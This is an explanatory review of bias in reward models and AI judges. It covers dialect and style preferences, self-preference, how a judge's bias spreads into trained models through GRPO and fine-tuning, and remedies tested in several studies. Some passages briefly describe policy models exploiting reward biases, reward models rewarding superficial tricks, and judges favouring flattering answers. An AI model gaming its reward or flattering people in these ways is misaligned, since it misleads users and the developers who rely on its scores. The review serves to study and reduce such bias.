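Reber and colleagues tested the method by measuring the effect of beginning a film review with a vowel, which should not change the score. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. An auditor who compared only these two versions would conclude that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected text to begin with a vowel again, and the score remained −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it estimated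 an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, its estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

The correction can also change conclusions about real reward models. Earlier work often compared long answers with short ones in existing data and found that reward models favour the long ones. But long answers may also contain more information. Reber and colleagues used RATE and estimated much smaller effects of length. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the earlier comparisons.

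RATE assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption is plausible for a review's opening letter but doubtful for dialect. A language model translating into standard English will probably correct spelling, while one translating into African American English may add slang and misspellings because it associates them with the dialect. The effects of those changes would not cancel, and the audit would attribute them to grammar.

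*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini to translate 17,495 tweets from African American English into standard English and back, which worked for all but 16. Three native speakers then checked 2,000 examples for meaning and naturalness. All three gave the same answer about meaning 91.3% of the time, which measures their agreement, not how many translations were accurate.

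The researchers asked six language models whether each tweet was positive, negative or neutral. Gemma-3 gave the dialect and standard versions the same label 84.9% of the time. Bad translations might have caused some of the disagreements, so the researchers recalculated agreement using only tweets that kept the same label after being translated and back-translated, and whose back-translation the speakers had judged natural. Agreement rose only to 86.6%. Translation errors therefore seem to explain little of the inconsistency, especially as the screening probably favoured tweets with an obvious sentiment.

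Starting from real tweets also avoids building the dialect out of a few rules. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which artificial dialect understated the effect of real dialect, but Mire and colleagues found a more consistent penalty with artificial text. Auditors therefore can't assume that artificial dialect will understate the effect.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

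Rewriting can also test style features that aren't tied to a social group. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to create pairs of answers that differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each feature and asked three people to compare each pair. They then tested four reward models and three LLM judges.

Overall, the models chose the answer with the exaggerated feature more than 60% of the time. They preferred answers formatted as lists in 89.5% of pairs and longer answers in 60.1%. But people also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. LLM judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

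Comparing a model's choices with people's is a better test of bias than looking at the model's choices alone, but the disagreement rate mishandles ties. The human raters could declare a tie, whereas a reward model nearly always scores one answer slightly higher. The published formula counts a pair as favouring the exaggerated answer only if most people chose it, so a tie counts as a vote for the plainer one. A model that chose the exaggerated answer in such a pair would count as wrong even though people had no preference.

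A model can also choose answers with a given feature about as often as people do without agreeing with them on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them in 40.6% of pairs. The human rates are uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way because each feature had only 100 pairs.

Some rewrites may have changed the content as well as the style. In the researchers' example of length, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, while the long one also mentions jogging, cycling and 30 minutes a day. A reader might prefer the long answer for that advice. In the example of vagueness, the vaguer answer drops the claim that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes. Rewriting twice removes the effect of the rewriter's habits, but not the effect of content changes that come with the feature itself.

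Auditors can also test a feature in both directions. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They then added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, adding the feature raised the score in about 46% of cases, and removing it lowered the score in about 44%. Both happened in 36%. Some failures may come from poor rewrites, but a plausible explanation of a reward model's preferences still needs testing before an auditor relies on it.

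### Judges that prefer their own kind of writing

A judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. This self-preference is a style bias, but comparing the judge's scores for its own answers and another model's isn't enough to detect it, because the judge's answers may be better. Comparing AI-written résumés with human-written ones has the same problem, since the language model may have written more clearly or added achievements.

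An auditor can separate self-preference from quality by having two models rewrite the same résumés and then each judge both sets. The scores below are invented.

| Judge | Résumés rewritten by model A | Résumés rewritten by model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0 | 7.2 | +0.8 |
| Model B | 7.6 | 7.4 | +0.2 |

Both judges score A's versions higher, but A does so by 0.6 points more. If each judge adds the same bonus to its own writing, the bonus is half of that, or 0.3 points, and A's résumés would score 0.5 points higher without it. This bonus would help applicants who used the same model as the employer.

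The calculation assumes that the judges use the scale in the same way and value the same qualities. If A values concise writing more than the other judge does, and also writes more concisely, the audit will count this as self-preference, though the effect on an applicant is the same either way. People must also check that neither model has invented qualifications, because the two judges might weigh them differently.

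Self-preference can also distort other audits. If a judge's own model family rewrites a text once, the judge may prefer the rewrite regardless of which feature the auditor meant to change. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o wrote the answers and was one of the judges. Rewriting twice left similar traces of GPT-4o's style in both answers in each pair, so a general preference for that style should not have favoured either one.

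### When is a style preference a bias?

Unlike a name, style can affect how useful a text is. A vague answer gives the reader less information, and a list may be easier to follow than a paragraph. A judge's preference for a style is therefore a bias only if it is stronger than the style's usefulness to the intended reader justifies, or if the task says that style should not count.

Human preferences are a reasonable standard for lists and jargon if the raters resemble the people who will read the answers. They are a poor standard for dialect because raters can be prejudiced, and a judge that agreed with them perfectly would reproduce their prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when he gave an alibi in African American English.

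To test clarity more fairly, an auditor could give both versions of an answer to readers who know the dialect and ask them questions about its content. If they understand both equally well, a lack of clarity can't justify a lower score for the dialect version. African American English has consistent grammatical rules, so a missing "is" doesn't show that the writer was careless.

Whether dialect should affect a judgment also depends on the judgment's purpose. A teacher grading a physics explanation has no reason to deduct marks for dialect, but an examiner testing formal standard English does. An employer could reasonably require standard English of a copy editor but would struggle to justify requiring it of a warehouse worker.

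A chatbot's own answers are a harder case, because speakers of a dialect may not want a machine to imitate it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours answers in standard English could therefore match what some of these users want. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that Black users find it hurtful when a model corrects their writing, and that they want to choose when it uses the dialect. A reward model that always scores standard English higher would mark down answers in the dialect even when a user has chosen it.

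## How does a judge's bias reach the model trained on it, and what reduces it?

A judge's bias affects a policy model only if it changes which responses training rewards, and that happens most often when the responses are close in quality. Suppose a reward model scores answers in standard English 0.24 points too high. If two answers are otherwise equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the one in standard English a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%. If that answer would lead by 2 points without the bonus, the bonus raises its chance only from 88.1% to 90.4%.

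### From a slight preference to a habit

If an AI judge with this bias labels 1,000 evenly matched pairs, about 560 of its labels will favour standard English, and a reward model that fits those labels will learn the same bias.

A reward model can also learn a stronger preference than its training data contain. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 records from the preference data behind the four reward models they tested. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then used rewritten pairs to isolate each of their five style features. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models apparently learned general preferences from slight tendencies in the data.

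Training the policy model can strengthen a preference further. Let β be the weight that developers give to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy model that best balances reward against this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(r/β).

A bonus of b therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured style by e^(b/β). Suppose a model initially writes half of its answers in standard English, and the two styles would score equally without the 0.24-point bonus. The share of standard English answers then rises to 56% with β = 1 and to 92% with β = 0.1. Training often stops before reaching this optimum, but the formula shows how a small bias in the judge can produce a large shift in the policy model's style.

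Reward models for images can have similar effects. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that using them to optimise an image generator changed the demographic mix of the people in its images. A developer who uses such a model only to pick the best of several images, or to select training data, introduces the same bias into the selection.

### What cancels within a prompt

Some biases that an audit can measure have no effect on training. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the policy model writes several responses to one prompt, and the training algorithm converts each reward r_i into an advantage:

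A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose three answers score 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0 when the prompt mentions a white user, and 4.76, 5.26 and 5.76 when it mentions a Black user. The advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 in both cases, so the constant difference in scores cancels. The same is true of the constant preference of about 0.24 points for white and male prompts that Demir and colleagues found in a Skywork reward model.

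The estimated bonus for answers written for the demographic group in the prompt is about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. It does not cancel out when responses to the same prompt are compared, because only some of them contain content tailored to the group, and the bonus raises their scores relative to the others. Its influence depends on how much the scores vary. A bonus of 0.15 equals 0.3 standard deviations if scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.075 if it is 2.

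A bias also has no effect if the responses don't differ in the feature that triggers it. Some reward models give much higher scores to answers that open with "I am a woman", but training can't reinforce this opening in a policy model that never writes it.

### Reinforcement learning with a biased reward model

Demir and colleagues also tested what happens when a model trains on these scores. They first used 10,000 prompts from conversations that mentioned no people to teach Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, to answer questions. The resulting model treated groups much alike. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on pairs of prompts in which race or gender should not affect the answer, using the Skywork model's scores as rewards.

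Ordinary GRPO raised the quality scores but widened the differences between groups. On DiscrimEval, a test that asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, the model trained with ordinary GRPO had a larger gap between groups in the odds of a "yes" than models trained with any of the four alternatives tested. LLM judges also gave it the lowest ratings for offering the same advice, assuming the same ability and keeping the same tone across groups, and for avoiding unrequested remarks about race or gender. The paper plots the growth of the DiscrimEval gap but doesn't report its size as a number.

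The reward model's bias may not explain all of this growth. The starting model was unhelpful, and learning to write fuller answers could itself create more room for differences. Training another copy with a reward model that had no such bonus would separate the two explanations. But all four alternatives changed only the training objective and still slowed the growth of bias, which suggests that the rewards contributed to it.

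| Method | What it does | Problem that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts | Answers begin alike but drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Averages the scores an answer gets under both prompts | Adds whole paragraphs about race or gender |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Pushes the average scores under the two prompts together | Frames answers around identity or diversity |
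| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Compares both groups' answers under the same prompt | Adds some unrequested remarks and disclaimers |

A model trained with Response Matching can give different advice to users of different races. When asked about savings, it told a white user to diversify their income and invest, but told a Black user to look for workshops and loan assistance from Black-led institutions and churches. Both answers recommended an emergency fund.

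Reward Symmetrization fails partly because an average doesn't show how unequal the scores are. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both. Reward Expectation Matching is flawed because it compares scores from different prompts, so the constant 0.24-point shift counts as a difference in the answers.

The transformed version avoids this flaw by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt. Under the prompt about a woman, it compares the average score of the answers written for her with that of the answers written for a man, after swapping words such as "he" and "she". It does the same under the prompt about a man, and penalises the squared difference under each prompt. Any constant preference for one prompt cancels because it shifts both averages equally.

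This method received the highest ratings from the LLM judges, and its quality scores were similar to those of ordinary GRPO. Before reinforcement learning, the reward model scored answers written for the user's own group almost the same as the converted answers written for the other group, but afterward it scored the own-group answers 0.41 to 0.97 points higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this means it would prefer the own-group answer 60% to 73% of the time, so the method slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it.

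The benefit also depended on the training data. When the researchers added training prompts for which race or gender should affect the answer, the DiscrimEval gap grew as large with the transformed method as with ordinary GRPO. The model trained with the transformed method also answered fewer questions correctly when different treatment was appropriate, though LLM judges rated its open-ended answers to such prompts higher.

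Measured bias also depends on the test. On BBQ's multiple-choice questions, the model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased than the starting model even though its written answers had become more biased, so a developer who checked only BBQ would have missed the problem.

### Adding a known amount of bias

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested the transfer more directly by controlling how much bias went into the labels. They asked language models to recommend a person one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, and varied only the person's name and pronouns.

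The researchers collected 400 preference labels from a language model, then, with probability q, reversed each label that went against the gender stereotype. If 55% of the original labels matched the stereotype, a q of 0.4 would raise that share to 73% on average, and a q of 1 to 100%. They fine-tuned five existing reward models on the altered labels. Each reward model then selected answers to 2,000 new prompts, and the researchers trained policy models to imitate the selected answers.

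As q increased, the policy models recommended stereotypical jobs substantially more often. They also recommended more films that people of the user's apparent gender tend to rate highly, even though the biased labels concerned only jobs. This is strong evidence that bias in preference labels can pass through a reward model and spread to another task.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how much ordinary biases spread, because the researchers injected a simple and often extreme bias and ran each training setting only once. The policy models also learned from a fixed set of candidate answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a policy model writes new answers as it improves and may find stronger ways to exploit a bias.

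### Where remedies act

A developer can intervene at several points between the judge's input and the policy model's training. The last column shows whether the studies discussed here tested each remedy's effect on a trained policy model.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Tested on a policy model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding identity | The text the judge sees | Loss of relevant information | No |
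| Telling the judge to ignore identity | The judge's prompt | Almost none | No |
| Adding counterfactual pairs | The reward model's training data | Rewriting and retraining | No |
| Editing internal representations | The judge's calculations | Access to the model's weights; some loss of ability | No |
| Fairness constraints | The reward model's training objective | Group labels for the training data | Yes |
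| Rubric-based rewards | The features the reward can use | Many judgments per response | Yes |
| Matched-pair rewards | The policy model's training objective | Paired prompts and extra scoring | Yes |

### Hiding identity or telling the judge to ignore it

Deleting a name leaves every other clue to identity in place, such as a college, a dialect or a paper that the model recognises.

Some questions also can't be answered properly without information about race or gender. Of the 2,582 prompt pairs that Demir and colleagues built, 379 needed answers that depended on race or gender, such as a health assessment or a list of female filmmakers. For another 466, either a tailored or a neutral answer was reasonable. A reward model without access to the user's group can't assess whether an answer meets these needs.

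An anti-bias instruction is very easy to add and leaves the information available, but models don't follow it reliably. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in its hiring experiments, even though every prompt contained such an instruction.

Gaebler and colleagues provide further evidence from a different bias, sycophancy. They had three models rank answers after reading Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document that discourages flattery and excessive agreement, and estimated how much each model's choices depended on features of the answers. Gemma 3 12B still favoured sycophantic answers, Qwen3 14B was close to neutral, and GPT-OSS 20B marked them down.

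### Teaching a reward model with counterfactual pairs

Adding examples to the training data can weaken the link between a cue and the raters' choices. Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each preference record and put random identity statements before the two answers. In one copy, the better answer might open with "I am a man" and the worse one with "I am a woman", and another copy might swap them. The better answer stayed the same in every copy, so the statements did not predict which answer raters had preferred.

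After this training, statements of identity had much less effect on the accuracy of a Llama 2 7B reward model, and the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly fell. Training on statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though less than training on gender statements did. However, the model now preferred answers without any statement of identity. This is a smaller problem than favouring one group, but a policy model trained on the reward model's scores could learn to avoid mentioning identity even when it is relevant.

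Bharadwaj and colleagues used less neutral pairs. They took records in which neither answer had a particular style feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original preference. After training on these pairs, the average rate at which four reward models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their RewardBench scores stayed about the same.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, percentage points |
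|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The increases show the risk of this design. Because the feature appears only in the losing answer, the reward model learns to dislike it instead of ignoring it. The original models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the new training widened the gap. Similarly, using one-sided pairs to correct a preference for one racial group could create a bias against that group. Kumar and colleagues' random assignment avoids this.

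Some of the improvement after such training may come from the extra training data. To check this, He and colleagues used automatically generated explanations to find superficial features that earned higher scores from reward models, added these features to rejected answers and retrained the models. For comparison, they trained other copies on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models resist superficial tricks.

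| Reward model | Original | More ordinary data | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

For each model, ordinary data produced more than half of the total improvement. The targeted pairs helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where they raised FsfairX's score from 62.6% to 70.4%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary data. The targeted pairs barely improved the Skywork model on either test. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their retrained models with the originals, so some of their improvement may also come from the additional data.

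### Editing internal representations

Karvonen and Marks changed the judge's calculations directly. As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave models synthetic descriptions of people whose race or gender was known and averaged the activations for each group. They then subtracted one group's average from another's and rescaled the result to get a direction u that represented race or gender inside the model.

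When the model later read a résumé, they changed each activation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The product v · u measures how far the activation v lies along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If white applicants averaged 3 on this measure and Black applicants averaged 1, the edit would set every applicant's value to 2 and leave the parts of the activation unrelated to u unchanged.

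Karvonen and Marks's edit reduced the gaps in interview rates in four open-weight models, usually to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It worked with different company descriptions and hiring rules. It also reduced the gaps between colleges on résumés without names, so it can help when hiding identity fails.

The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit that removed the direction completely left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

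Developers need access to a model's weights to make these edits, so they can't edit a model available only through a company's interface. They also need examples to find each direction. Karvonen and Marks tested only for bias between Black and white applicants and between men and women. They cite an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan that roughly halved racial bias but transferred poorly between prompts. The edit would also remove information when a judge needs it, as with some health questions.

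### Changing what the reward can learn

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the reward model's training when its average performance differs between groups. The paper proves that this makes a policy model trained on the reward model's scores fairer, provided that the policy model's training penalises movement from the starting model. On US census data about employment, the penalty reduced one measure of the difference between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy.

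A model with this guarantee can still fail a correspondence audit. The simplest version of the constraint compares the average probability that the reward model gives to the answers raters chose for each group. If raters prefer stereotypical answers for both men and women, a reward model could reproduce those choices equally well for both groups and satisfy the constraint. The method also needs group labels for the training data, and its guarantee is weaker when the smallest group has few examples.

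Gaebler and colleagues instead limited what a reward could depend on. They divided Claude's constitution into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model graded each answer on these criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the grades. One criterion measured whether an answer treated people differently because of their group, but it didn't record which group benefited, so the reward could use it to penalise unequal treatment but not to favour stereotypical recommendations.

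When the researchers trained policy models with this reward, adding stereotypical labels had little effect on the models' recommendations. But the comparison with ordinary reward models was uneven. The researchers fitted the rubric weights to 200 of the altered labels and to unaltered rankings from three other tasks, while the ordinary reward models trained only on the altered labels, using all 400, so the unaltered data may have weakened the bias in the rubric-based reward.

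Grading many criteria also takes much more computation than producing a single score. To detect unequal treatment, the system has to remove the identity information from a prompt, generate a new answer and compare it with the original answer. Mistakes in this comparison and biased patterns captured by the other criteria can both affect the reward.
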